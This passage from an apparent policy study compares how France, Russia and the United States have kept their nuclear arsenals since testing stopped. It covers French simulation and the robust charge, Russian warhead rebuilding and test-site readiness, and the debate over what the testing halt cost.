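President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992 as a gesture towards disarmament after the Soviet moratorium. According to CEA (2025), the weapons division's official history, he did not really consult the division or the armed forces. Roger Baléras, who directed the division, thought the halt came too early. He first wanted to explode a new kind of device that would tolerate small errors, and to run some heavily instrumented tests. The division also remembered how hard the Americans had found it to restart testing and certify new warheads after the pause of 1958 to 1961.

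Mitterrand still let the division prepare one test a year, up to building the container that would hold the device at the bottom of a shaft in the Pacific. Vincenzo Salvetti, a later director of the division, described this at a closed parliamentary hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2023). The arrangement kept the test crews in practice and gave the division time to get ready for a permanent stop. In 1993 a commission under Admiral Jacques Lanxade, the chief of the defence staff, recommended new tests. Mitterrand held none, but Jacques Chirac resumed testing within months of succeeding him.

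The series ran from 5 September 1995 to 27 January 1996 in French Polynesia, despite worldwide protest. One explosion was for certifying the TN 75, a new submarine warhead, and the other five were for Simulation. The six tests brought the French total to 210, with 17 in Algeria and 193 in Polynesia. Negotiators still finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, and France signed it that September and ratified it in 1998.

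### A warhead with room for error

France has four missile submarines with 16 missiles each, so its designers tried to maximise the performance of each warhead. Developing the TN 75 warhead took 26 tests, about one in eight of all French nuclear tests. Salvetti told the deputies that only nuclear tests had let designers work so close to the thresholds below which a weapon fails.

In its last test series, the division proved a device it calls the robust charge, which stays well away from those thresholds. The device therefore has a wide margin, as American laboratories use the term. Small differences in manufacture and weak points in the physics models matter less as a result.

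The CEA has since put two new warheads into service on this basis. It certified the TNA, which aircraft carry on a cruise missile, in 2009, and the TNO, for submarines, in 2015. Nobody has exploded either of them. The certification works roughly as follows:

1. Designers start from the robust charge of 1995 and 1996.
2. They calculate the new warhead's explosion with a fixed package of codes, input data and rules for using them, which the division calls a guarantee standard.
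3. They run the same codes on past French tests. They know the shape of each old device and the instruments that measured it, so the gap between calculation and record shows how uncertain the codes are.
4. They check single stages of the explosion in laboratory experiments.
5. The division's director guarantees the warhead to the president.

Checking simulation codes against old tests has the same weakness in France as in the United States, because the people who write the codes already know the results. French designers, like the Americans who proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead in the mid-2000s, wanted to give up some performance for a wider margin. The French tested their robust charge before France stopped testing, whereas the Americans proposed theirs after the US halt, and critics objected that it had never been tested. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the French advantage remains,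 because it is secret how far the TNA and TNO warheads depart from the tested charge.

The French system also has fewer people in a position to object than the American one, because France has no second design laboratory to check the first. The CEA designs and makes the warheads, and still legally owns them after they enter service. According to CEA's history, only its weapons director can guarantee them. The weapons division cites its published research and the university scientists who use its laser as evidence of its competence, but those scientists do not see warhead designs. A mistake shared by the whole division would therefore be more likely to persist in France than in the United States.

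### X-rays of an implosion

Instead of testing the whole device, the CEA now does what it calls validation by parts, using one large installation for the implosion and another for the nuclear stages. According to the CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), the records of old tests are the only data for checking the complete sequence and cannot be replaced.

For the implosion, the division built AIRIX, a machine that took flash X-ray pictures of heavy metal as explosives crushed it. AIRIX began work around the end of 1999 at Moronvilliers, in north-eastern France, and carried out all the implosion experiments needed for the TNA and the TNO. In 2012 the CEA shut it down and moved it to Valduc, in Burgundy, where it became the first part of a new installation called Epure. Epure opened in 2014 and has since gained two more X-ray lines of sight, so scientists can photograph an implosion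 from several angles or at several moments.

Experiments at Epure can use plutonium. Salvetti explained that the metal's density starts at about 16 times that of water and must be compressed to 50 or 60 times that of water before it fissions as a weapon requires, and that there must also be enough of it. The crews at Valduc use reduced-scale models so that the experiments release no nuclear energy. The X-ray flash lasts 60 nanoseconds and delivers a dose about 100,000 times that of a medical X-ray.

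France therefore needs no tunnels for this work, unlike the United States, but its codes have to extrapolate the results from a small model to a full-sized primary. France also describes its legal limit strictly. CEA's *Les grands principes du TICE* (2026), a panel from an exhibition on the treaty, lists experiments "without release of fission energy" among the permitted activities.

### The Laser Mégajoule and the computers

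To study the nuclear stages of a weapon's explosion, the CEA built the Laser Mégajoule at Le Barp, near Bordeaux. It works like the American laser NIF. Its designers planned 176 beams with a total energy of about 1.3 megajoules, less than two-thirds of what NIF used when it first achieved ignition.

The CEA first built a four-beam prototype, which ran some 40 series of experiments before it closed in 2014. Construction of the full laser began in 2003 but met delays. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy warned of major technical and budgetary difficulties and said the credibility of the French deterrent was at stake. Another deputy, Cornut-Gentille, complained in *Question écrite n° 115881* that the defence ministry had postponed the opening until 2014 to save money.

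The laser opened that October with only some of its beams and produced its first fusion reactions in 2019. In January 2023 the CEA was still adding beams, and its capsules contained deuterium but not the tritium that NIF uses for its record shots.

The computers arrived more steadily. The CEA developed most of them with the French firm Bull, now part of Atos, partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The computing power available to weapon designers grew 500,000-fold in about twenty years, according to the CEA, and a complete calculation of a weapon now takes less than a week. The table lists the installations alongside the warheads.

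| Year | Installation | Warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | AIRIX makes its first qualification shot | |
| 2001 | TERA computer, 5 teraflops | |
| 2002 | Four-beam prototype laser | |
| 2005 | TERA 10 computer, 60 teraflops | |
| 2009 | | TNA certified |
| 2010 | TERA 100 computer, 1 petaflop | |
| 2013 | | Production of TNO begins |
| 2014 | Epure and part of the Laser Mégajoule open | |
| 2015 | | TNO certified |
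| 2016–2017 | TERA 1000 computer, 25 petaflops | |
| 2019 | First fusion reactions at the Laser Mégajoule | |
| 2021–2024 | EXA1 computer, over 100 petaflops | |

The French government has called the laser the largest investment in the programme, but it had little to do with certifying the warheads now in service. The CEA certified the TNA five years before the laser opened, and started producing the TNO a year before it opened. The CEA also certified the TNA with less computing power than the 100 teraflops that American planners had aimed for. It could probably do without the laser and the extra computing power because the warheads have a wide margin, and designers who stay far from the thresholds can manage with less exact physics.

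The stronger argument for the laser is its role in training weapon designers and in work on later warheads. In its 2016 account, the CEA names training experts as the main difficulty for a country without tests. Designers who guaranteed French weapons used to have several successful tests behind them, each of which had compared their forecast with a measurement. Apprentices now make forecasts for experiments at Epure and the Laser Mégajoule, supervised by experienced engineers, and need about ten years to learn the whole job. Like their American colleagues, they never see a forecast of a warhead's yield checked against a nuclear test.

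### Money

The CEA put public investment in Simulation at about €7 billion over its first 20 years, or €350 million a year, and said that the programme had met its schedule and budget. It met the schedule only if measured against the revised date for the laser, which in 2016 still lacked most of what its designers had planned. In 2019 the French publisher ECLM published a critical book with a chapter title claiming that the programme's cost had exploded. The Court of Auditors examines the weapons division about every four years, and Salvetti told the deputies that it always remarks on how clearly the state governs the nuclear programmes. That is praise for their management and doesn't address their cost.

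The French defence ministry estimated that guaranteeing warheads by simulation costs 60 per cent less than it did with tests, a figure repeated in the CEA's history. The Americans had expected their substitute to cost about as much as testing. The history does not specify which years or expenses the ministry compared. Part of the saving may come from ending the Pacific operation, since France no longer has to ship devices, crews and instruments there or keep military units in the region to support them. The division's total budget, €2.7 billion in 2023, cannot be used to check the estimate because it also pays for naval reactors and nuclear materials.

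### Sharing Epure with Britain

Britain used to test its devices at the American site in Nevada, so it lost its test site when Clinton extended the moratorium. Like France, it then needed images of implosions, on nearly the same timetable. In November 2010 the two governments signed a treaty to share Epure and a centre at Aldermaston, in England, that develops X-ray machines and detectors.

France and Britain agreed to split equally the costs of building Epure, operating it for several decades and eventually dismantling it, though France had already committed to the project and paid for the first phase alone. Salvetti estimated that the British contribution saved France €400 million over about 15 years, half in construction and half in running costs. Some 40 of the 100 people who work at Epure are British. French law requires a French head of the installation, and the deputy head is British.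 Each country carries out its own experiments and keeps its designs and materials to itself.

British scientists also use NIF and take part in American experiments, so Britain maintains its warheads without owning a laser of that class or a full set of implosion machines. This costs much less than the American or French approach, but Britain depends on two allies for continued access. The treaty with France reduces this risk by covering decades of use. The arrangement also shows that states can share the instruments that replace a test without sharing the weapon. Joint tests would have made it harder to keep weapon designs private, because an explosion reveals so much about a design.

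### Closing the Pacific test site

Chirac promised to close the test site for good, and workers finished dismantling it in 1998. France was the first country to do this. The United States kept its site in Nevada, and Russia kept its site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

France could close the site partly because it had already tested the charge its future warheads would depend on. It also had no other use for the atolls. The United States uses its Nevada site, which is on the mainland, for subcritical experiments, while France could do its plutonium work in Burgundy. Politics also made the decision simpler in France. Clinton had to promise test readiness to win support for the treaty, whereas Mitterrand and Chirac each decided the matter as president.

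France gave up its readiness to test. It can still withdraw from the treaty, but it would first have to find a new site, drill shafts and assemble new crews, so it could not answer a Russian or Chinese test with one of its own within months. A flaw in the robust charge would also cause trouble. The TNA and the TNO both rely on the same idea and the same codes, so one mistake could affect both, and the division would have to correct it without a nuclear test. The TN 75, which was tested, was still in service in 2023 and gave some protection against such a flaw, but the CEA has already extended its life three times.

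In return, France can credibly commit not to test. Other governments cannot easily mistake its laboratory work for preparations at a test site. The CEA says that successive heads of the treaty organisation have visited its installations and confirmed that these comply with the treaty.

### New warheads and a larger arsenal

French governments have described the limits of Simulation in different ways. Before the 2000 budget, the government told the deputy Christian Estrosi in a written reply that the programme would maintain the weapons developed in the last test series, and that new types would require new tests. The 2008 defence white paper, quoted in the CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026), also ruled out new families of weapons but allowed changes to keep up with ageing, enemy defences and technology. That leaves plenty of room for design changes. The CEA replaces a warhead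 after roughly 20 years and treats each replacement as a chance to adapt the design to new missile defences, whereas the American laboratories refurbish theirs to last decades longer.

A third phase of Simulation runs from 2024 to 2035. The division wants to use it to optimise future weapons, and is already working on warheads for later submarine missiles and for an air-launched missile due around 2035. Salvetti's remark about the TN 75 implies that designers cannot match its refinement again without tests. Better codes may still let them move closer to it, but each step would use up some of the margin that made the robust charge safe to certify without a test.

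Simulation has also made it possible for France to build more warheads of the types it has. In 2020 President Macron put the ceiling at 300, but the Ministry of Armed Forces now lists a larger arsenal among the changes in French doctrine. A test ban does not limit how many copies of a certified warhead a state may make. France may be limited more by its supply of weapons material, because it stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium in 1996, then dismantled the plants, and now recycles material from its existing stock. Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, asks whether that stock is large enough for the planned increase.

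## Russia's mix of warhead production, laboratory work and test readiness

Russia appears to rebuild its warheads more often than France, which replaces its own about every 20 years. Russia therefore has less need than the United States to predict how an old warhead will behave. It also runs plutonium experiments, has two weapons laboratories and keeps its Arctic test site open. Russia publishes very little about this, so most accounts combine a few official statements with satellite images and outside estimates.

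### Rebuilding warheads on a cycle

Bukharin, in *A Breakdown of Breakout*, pieced the production system together in 2002. He was a researcher at Princeton and, with no official data, relied on sources such as a general's newspaper interview, a parliamentary hearing and a press report. In his reconstruction, a warhead goes through the following cycle:

1. It spends about three years deployed with its missile or other delivery system.
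2. The military sends it back to an assembly plant, where workers refurbish and modernise it.
3. It goes into storage until its next deployment.
4. After 10 to 15 years the plant takes it apart for good and builds a replacement.

Russian warheads have short lives because of the way the plants make them. General Evgeni Maslin, who had run the defence ministry directorate that looks after the warheads, said that the chemical explosive starts to crack after about ten years in storage. Bukharin thought that the casings around the pits might have faulty welds, which would let the plutonium corrode and swell. The Soviet Union was already rebuilding warheads when it could still test them, so it did not adopt the practice as a substitute for testing. American factories also replaced warheads before they wore out, until production stopped in 1989, according to *Responsive Infrastructure* (Scheber,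 2025).

Russia regularly rebuilds its warheads, so it avoids the hardest question in American stewardship, which is how pits older than any tested ones will behave. A Russian pit that is at most 15 years old is much closer in age to those exploded in Soviet tests.

If Bukharin's figures for warhead lifetimes still hold, Russian plants have rebuilt the arsenal two or three times since the last Soviet test. Most American warheads date from the testing era, whereas Russian warheads are recent copies of older designs. Each rebuild risks introducing the small manufacturing changes that the 1995 JASON panel warned about. Workers who build warheads every year are less likely to make such changes by accident, but the plants also modernise warheads on purpose. Nobody outside Russia knows how its designers decide whether a new copy is good enough.

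### Plants and plutonium

The Soviet Union had four large warhead assembly plants. Russia planned to keep two of them, at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny, and to cut the workforce at the four sites from about 30,000 to 8,000 by 2005. It also planned to make all its pits at one plant instead of two, in Ozersk in the Urals.

Bukharin estimated the output such a system needs by dividing the stockpile by the life of a warhead. In the mid-1980s, 40,000 warheads with ten-year lives would have required 4,000 new ones a year. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts today's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. By the same calculation, Russia would have to build roughly 290 to 440 a year if warheads last 10 to 15 years. The United States plans to produce 80 pits a year.

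The estimate of Russia's annual warhead production depends on uncertain inputs. The warhead lifetimes come from reports more than twenty years old, and newer designs may last longer. The stockpile estimate rests partly on a figure of about 4,600 that American commanders published in March 2026, the first such disclosure in over thirty years. Kristensen and colleagues write that many of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons are several decades old and that it is highly uncertain how many remain active. If the plants have not rebuilt those weapons, annual production is lower than estimated.

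Russia no longer makes new plutonium for weapons. It probably builds warheads for its new missiles from recycled material, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation* lists 88 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, or about 20 kilograms for each warhead in the stockpile, several times what a pit needs. Russia has promised not to use another 40 tonnes in weapons, of which 25 tonnes are in old pits in a store that the United States helped to build (NTI 2024). In 2025 Russia left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus plutonium. It already had more than enough to keep rebuilding its existing warheads, though Army Recognition, a defence trade publication, saw the withdrawal as securing material for future ones.

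Working factories make it easier for Russia to forgo testing but can increase the risk to other countries. In 2002 the Pentagon official Douglas Feith cited Russia's "warm production base" to the Senate as a reason to store American warheads rather than destroy them. Bukharin replied that Russia could make at most 2,000 pits a year and would lack missiles to carry most of the new warheads, while the United States could assemble 4,000 warheads in a year from its 5,000 spare pits. American pits have since turned out to last longer than the 40 to 60 years he assumed, which strengthens his case in one respect. The test ban does not limit production in either country.

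### Experiments on Novaya Zemlya

Russia carries out subcritical experiments in tunnels at its test site on Novaya Zemlya. In 1998 the nuclear ministry at first denied that these planned "hydrodynamic experiments" would involve radioactive material, but by December a deputy minister, Lev Ryabev, had admitted that they used weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium (Nilsen 1998).

The experiments were frequent at first, with five in 1998, a series in September 1999 and seven the following winter, according to Bellona (2000), a Norwegian environmental group that has followed the site since 1990. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Renewed US-Russian Controversy over Nuclear Testing*, the ministry said that each experiment used only about 100 grams of plutonium and that the purpose was to check the warheads' safety and reliability. If that figure is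 right, the experiments could show how a piece of plutonium responds to a shock but not how a full-sized pit implodes.

The programme seems to have lapsed for a time. In 2012 a Russian newspaper quoted an unnamed source at Rosatom, the state corporation that designs and makes the warheads, as saying that experiments would resume to inspect the ageing stockpile. Rosatom's spokesman declined to comment (Bellona 2012). Satellite images then showed a new tunnel complex and four buildings under construction. Lewis (2018), an American satellite-imagery analyst, suggested that the complex might be a dedicated laboratory like the American one in Nevada. He estimated a rate of about five experiments a year, several times the American rate. In June 2021 the general in charge of the site confirmed that "non-nuclear" explosive experiments were under way to check the arsenal's reliability, according to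 the Organization for World Peace.

Official statements show that Russia does these experiments with plutonium. Lewis inferred the pace and the purpose of the new tunnels, and no public source gives any results from the experiments.

Lewis points out that preparations for a subcritical experiment look identical to those for a very small nuclear test, so satellite images cannot settle the American accusation that Russia has secretly carried out very small tests. He proposed that each country confine its subcritical experiments to one facility and let the other monitor it. There is a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. In response, each government exploded a device so that both could calibrate their seismic instruments.

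### Computers and the Sarov laser

Russia has two laboratories that design warheads, at Sarov and Snezhinsk. In principle they can check each other's work, which France's single weapons division cannot do. Both inherited the results of Soviet tests, but there is no public account of how well their codes reproduce those results. In March 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, inspected "digital, supercomputer and laser technologies" at Sarov, according to TASS's *Russia's defense chief inspects laser innovations at Sarov federal nuclear center*. His visit confirms that Sarov works on supercomputers but does not show how powerful they are or how much the warhead designers rely on them. Even less is public about computing at Snezhinsk.

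The UFL-2M laser at Sarov is better documented, though its present state is unclear. Russia announced it in 2012. Rosatom's *Laser Construction* (2013) described a machine with 192 beams, in a building the size of two football fields and as tall as a ten-storey block. Rosatom said it would deliver more than two megajoules, more than any Western laser. The design was then finished, and construction was due to begin within a year.

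Ten years later, in June 2023, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin visited Sarov and congratulated the staff on having built "the world's most powerful" laser, according to Interfax's *Mishustin shown world's most powerful laser built at research center in Sarov*. The report did not give the energy of any shot or the number of working beams. Vladimir Tikhonchuk, a laser physicist at the University of Bordeaux who has followed the project since 2013, doubts that Russia will complete it, according to WIRED's *Russia Is Powering Up a Giant Laser to Test Its Nuclear Weapons*. His information is also limited, since he last spoke to a Sarov scientist in 2019. Russia may be running part of the laser, as France did for years with its Laser Mégajoule, but there is no public evidence of a shot at the planned energy. The American laser NIF has reached 2.2 megajoules.

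Whatever state the laser is in, it gives Sarov a way to train people. About 300 specialists worked on it in 2023, and 30 per cent were under 35, too young to have taken part in a nuclear test.

### From ratification to withdrawal

The Soviet Union conducted its last test in a Novaya Zemlya tunnel on 24 October 1990, and Russia has not tested since it became a separate state. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and ratified it on 30 June 2000. During the ratification debate, the head of the Russian nuclear ministry accused the United States of testing secretly at low yields. The United States now makes a similar accusation against Russia. Russia nevertheless kept urging the United States to ratify, and the American refusal caused resentment among Russian weapon scientists, according to Lewis.

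In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin accused the United States of preparing to test and said that "if the United States conducts tests, then we will" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Nuclear Test Sites Are Too Damn Busy*, 2023). That October he told a conference in Sochi that he was not ready to say whether Russia needed tests. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist close to him, wanted Russia to test "at least once" to frighten the West. In November Putin signed the law that withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia remains a signatory, which puts it in the same legal position as the United States.

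The exchange sharpened after President Trump called in autumn 2025 for American tests. On 5 November Belousov told Russia's Security Council that it was advisable to start preparing at once for full-scale tests on Novaya Zemlya. Putin instead asked officials for "coordinated proposals on the possible start of work to prepare" for testing, according to Mediazona's *Strategic bureaucratese* (2025). The Russian journalist Farida Rustamova read the statements as a warning to Trump to "mind his language" (Novaya Gazeta Europe 2025).

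A year later, Russia's position was still conditional. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. He said Russia wanted to avoid testing but would respond if the United States or another state tested, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (2026).

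### How ready the test site is

Russian officials say the country could test quickly. Rear Admiral Andrei Sinitsyn, who heads the Novaya Zemlya site, told a state newspaper in September 2024 that it was "fully ready" for full-scale testing. He had reason to say so even if it was false, because Russia's threat to answer an American test depends on the site seeming ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also states that Russia keeps a testing capability there, but not how long a test would take to prepare.

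Analysts have read the same satellite pictures differently. In September 2023 Lewis reported more construction at Severny, the site's main settlement, than at any time since testing ended, including what would be its largest building. He thought Russia might want to station more people there or work there all year. He gave subcritical experiments and preparations to answer an American test as possible reasons, but said the reason was unclear. A few weeks later The Barents Observer's *No signs of any imminent nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya* (2023), written with help from Bellona, found nothing at the tunnels beyond the continuing subcritical programme and said the new buildings could simply replace Soviet ones.

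The two readings are compatible, because Lewis was describing the settlement and Bellona the tunnels. A nuclear test would need a tunnel, so Bellona's evidence is more relevant to whether a test was imminent. But Russia may already have a suitable tunnel. The Barents Observer identified one about 14 kilometres from Severny that crews first prepared in the early 2000s and worked on again from 2016 until at least 2021. Pictures from August 2025 showed activity of unknown purpose at another tunnel complex, 5.5 kilometres south of the settlement.

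Such signs have misled observers before. In 1997 American officials saw unusual activity at the site in satellite pictures, then detected a seismic event and protested to Moscow, but the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea. In August 2026 two Russian aircraft that track missile flights arrived on Novaya Zemlya, but The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) linked them to a nuclear-powered cruise missile, not to a warhead test. The evidence suggests that Russia could resume testing fairly soon, but it does not show whether Russia has decided to or whether preparation would take weeks or many months.

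### Whether the halt needed the science

Russia has gone 36 years without a nuclear test, and it had no large laser for at least the first 33 of them. In that time it deployed new missiles, probably with newly built warheads. A country can therefore keep an arsenal without either tests or a megajoule laser. France's certification of two warheads before its Laser Mégajoule was ready also suggests this. Russia's working factories let it deal with ageing by building new warheads.

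Russia's factories come closest to the remanufacturing that Mello and his co-authors wanted instead of the new laboratory science. But Russia also kept both laboratories, repeated its plutonium experiments and began building its own giant laser, even though its factories could replace old warheads. Its scientists may have wanted data to judge the rebuilt warheads, to work on new designs, or to have machines like the American ones. Rebuilding warheads requires a permanent industry of pit and assembly plants, which the United States no longer had when it chose its laboratory programme.

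The evidence about Russia's confidence in its warheads has a larger gap. Russia publishes nothing comparable to the yearly American assessments, so its leaders may be less sure of their warheads than their statements suggest. None of the public calls for testing described here cited a faulty warhead. Kovalchuk wanted to frighten the West, while Putin, Belousov and Ulyanov all spoke of answering the United States. The lack of reported faults is weak evidence that the warheads are sound, because officials would have good reason to hide a fault. The stated reasons for testing are better evidence of what could end Russia's halt. Russia has said it will keep to the halt only if other countries do not test, and improving its laboratories would not remove that condition.

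## What the testing halt cost and whether substitutes held it up

The United States, France and Russia have each gone more than thirty years without a nuclear test, but they have maintained their arsenals in different ways. The United States built laboratories, France tested one robust design and then closed its test site, and Russia kept its warhead factories running. It is fairly easy to work out what each country gave up, but harder to show that these arrangements are why none of them resumed testing.

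### What the laboratories cost

Reis's team estimated that stockpile stewardship would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had cost. They therefore write that there would be no "peace dividend". Miller gives much smaller figures. The government spent $548 million on nuclear testing in 1985, or $1.65 billion in today's money by his conversion. He puts the running costs of NIF, the ignition laser, at about $400 million a year, and NNSA's whole budget for research, testing and engineering at $3.28 billion.

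Critics compared the programme's cost with average spending over the Cold War. The Los Alamos Study Group's *DOE's "science-based" stockpile stewardship and management program* puts that average at $3.7 billion a year. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mello and his co-authors give about $4 billion for roughly the same activities.

| Sum per year | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $4 billion to $5 billion | The whole new strategy for the weapons complex, as planned in the early 1990s |
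| $3.7 billion to $4 billion | Average Cold War spending on research, testing, production and waste, in late-1990s prices |
| $4.53 billion | The request for weapons activities in fiscal year 2000, without waste management |
| $548 million ($1.65 billion today) | Nuclear testing alone in 1985 |
| $3.28 billion | NNSA's research, testing and engineering today |
| $400 million | Running NIF today |

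The $1.65 billion figure for 1985 covers only the tests. Other parts of that year's budget paid for the designers, computers and non-nuclear experiments that the laboratories also needed. Today's $3.28 billion research budget pays for work on new warheads as well as for the experiments that replace tests. The two figures therefore don't show that the substitute costs twice as much as testing.

Totals for the whole weapons complex are easier to compare. By the critics' figures, the programme's annual cost in the late 1990s was 13 to 22 per cent above the Cold War average. The true gap was probably wider, because the Cold War average includes waste management. Cold War spending also paid for about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types and more than 1,000 tests. The critics wanted to show a large gap, and Mello helped produce both averages, but the figures are close to what Reis's team expected.

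Spending has grown since then, and inflation explains only part of the rise. The weapons complex received $7.2 billion in fiscal year 2012, according to the Arms Control Association. Much of today's spending is on new warheads and factories, which a country that tested would also have to buy. GAO reports cost estimates of up to $28 billion for a single warhead programme.

The French defence ministry's unexplained estimate of 60 per cent is the only official claim of a large saving. Russia gives no comparable figures and would have needed its factories with or without tests.

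### Would a few tests be cheaper?

At a symposium in December 2025, Mark Schneider called stewardship "far more costly and much less certain" than testing, according to Trachtenberg's *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026). He also said that extending a warhead's life costs several times as much as developing it did. In his September 2025 paper, *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, he wrote that one year's running costs for NIF would pay to restart testing and conduct enough tests to assure the whole stockpile. He thought the money would also cover developing new weapons.

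Miller replied in his November 2025 assessment that testing in 1985 cost four times as much, in today's money, as NIF does. Testing would cost even more now, because rules have tightened and costs in the weapons complex have risen faster than inflation.

Miller's comparison is not quite fair, because the 1985 budget paid for a full year of regular testing and Schneider wants only a few tests. But a short series would still need a working test site, drilling crews and instruments, and those costs do not shrink in proportion to the number of tests. Miller does not estimate the price of a short series, so his figures cast doubt on Schneider's claim but do not disprove it.

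Miller thinks what the laboratories would have to give up matters more. A testing programme on the 1985 scale would take half of NNSA's research budget, which he says would "decimate" the work that the annual assessments depend on. Laboratory directors have also testified that they would not divert money from simulation and experiments to prepare a test. Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official who spoke at the same symposium, replied that the money need not come from the laboratories, because Congress could set up a separate fund for test preparation.

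If Congress did that, it would be paying for testing on top of stewardship, so testing could not save money. Schneider's saving appears only if tests replace a large part of the programme. Each test would then show the laboratories whether one device had worked, but they would have fewer ways to find out why or to judge how the other warheads were ageing.

Schneider also blames stewardship for making life extension programmes slow and expensive. Miller blames the factories and the way the government manages them. He cites a bomb component that his group redesigned, built and tested in four months in 1974. That example doesn't show which of them is right, because the country then had both fast factories and nuclear tests. NNSA's record supports Miller better, because its worst delays have been in building plutonium plants and digging tunnels, which a nuclear test would not speed up.

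### Would tests reveal more?

Schneider compares a warhead that nobody has exploded in its current state to an aircraft that enters service without a test flight. Miller replies that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed on the first flight, and that warheads never went through a test programme like an aircraft's. Each nuclear test covered one set of conditions, usually on a device that differed from the deployed weapon.

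Schneider's best historical evidence comes from Miller's own 1987 report to Congress. After the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, the laboratories found that four designs in the stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve. One was the W47, the Polaris submarine missile's warhead, and a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds. Miller now replies that such faults were confined to the early years of the modern stockpile and are extremely unlikely to recur.

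The two halts also differ in ways that favour Miller's argument. The Polaris warhead was new, and the laboratories then had no programme to replace testing. Today's warheads are based on designs that the laboratories tested before 1992. His argument weakens as designs move further from the tested ones, as they may with the planned Navy warhead.

Scheber gave two examples of problems the laboratories have had to handle without a test. In one, a warhead type that is still in service failed a nuclear test before 1992, and nobody has explained why. Engineers changed the design and the servicing procedures, but the moratorium prevented them from confirming that the changes worked. In the other, the laboratories had doubts about a moving part that let the military choose between different outputs. They disabled the option instead of repairing the part and testing the repair.

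The halt had a real drawback in the second case, because the laboratories kept their confidence in the warhead by making it less useful. In the first case, the laboratories have accepted a risk that a test might have removed. Miller answers that in every case so far the remaining risk has been minimal, and that a test would not have reduced it much. Outsiders cannot check this, because the data on particular warheads are secret.

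The two sides also disagree about very small tests. Schneider quotes John Foster, a former director of Livermore, as saying that tests of less than one ton could give high confidence in how a weapon performs at low yield. Miller says that the hydronuclear tests of 1958 to 1961 released no more energy than four-tenths of a pound of explosive, and that such tests cost too much for the data they give. He considers well-instrumented subcritical experiments significantly more important.

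Schneider also argues that the cost of stewardship is pushing the country towards fewer types of warhead, so that a fault in one type would disable more of the arsenal. He doubts that designers can guard against this with wider margins, because adding plutonium or uranium would make the warheads less safe in an accident. Miller says that other methods can widen the margins and that the laboratories have used them whenever needed.

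On the public evidence, Miller has the better case about the warheads now in service. According to the Arms Control Association, a National Research Council panel also found in 2012 that the country could maintain its stockpile without tests, as long as it kept funding the work. Schneider's concern about inexperienced designers is harder to answer. He says current designers are the least experienced since the late 1940s, and Miller accepts that the skills needed for major changes to warheads have declined.

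### The four costs compared

| | United States | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Little or nothing saved | Official estimate of a 60 per cent saving, with no published basis | No figures |
| **Confidence in existing weapons** | Yearly assessments have never called for a test | New warheads derive from a charge tested in 1995–96 | Plants rebuild warheads often, but the government publishes no assessments |
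| **New capability forgone** | Designs have to stay near tested ones | Designers gave up the thin margins of the last tested warheads | Unknown, though new missiles probably carry newly built warheads |
| **Exposure if rivals break out** | Keeps a test site and a basic ability to test | No test site | Keeps a test site that its commander calls "fully ready" |

As far as outsiders can tell, the three countries lost little confidence in their weapons, though they maintained that confidence by different means. Having a good design or a working factory mattered more than having a laser on the scale of NIF, which was not essential to any of them.

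Of the drawbacks of halting tests, laboratory science does least to reduce exposure to rivals. The United States and Russia limit this exposure by keeping their test sites, which makes other governments suspicious. France relies on its allies and on other countries' restraint.

### The critics who thought the programme too large

Disarmament groups agreed with Schneider that stewardship cost too much, but drew the opposite conclusion. Mello and his co-authors called more than half of the $4.53 billion request unnecessary. They noted that, according to declassified documents, the laboratories had seen no need to test weapons in service for reliability, and asked why anyone then needed a replacement for those tests, unless the purpose was to design new weapons.

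In Miller's account of the testing era, new warheads regularly replaced old ones, which kept designers in practice. Once production and testing stopped, the laboratories had to judge weapons much older than any they had managed before. This justifies a research programme, but not its size. The department wanted more than $500 million for weapons computing in fiscal year 2000 and expected the cost to reach $754 million by 2003. Mello and his co-authors pointed out that engineers had designed every existing warhead on computers that would by then have cost perhaps $10,000.

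The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in 1997 that the government's plan explicitly sought the ability to design advanced new weapons without testing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997). The group said this would undermine the purpose of the test ban. The American laboratories have not used the programme to produce a radically new warhead, but they are now using it for the W87-1 and W93 warheads. In *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (2026), Prager and Córdova Carrizales raise the issue again for physicists choosing what to work on.

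### India's objection

India objected in 1996 that the draft treaty would ban explosions but leave countries with well-funded laboratories free to improve their weapons by other means. India refused to join the consensus in Geneva and has never signed the treaty.

India was right that the treaty leaves the nuclear powers free to improve their warheads. The American physicist Richard Garwin explained in 1997, in the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, how much harder the ban would be on a newcomer. A state that could not test would be less certain of an advanced implosion design than of a simple one, and less certain still of a boosted weapon. It would have very little confidence in a two-stage weapon.

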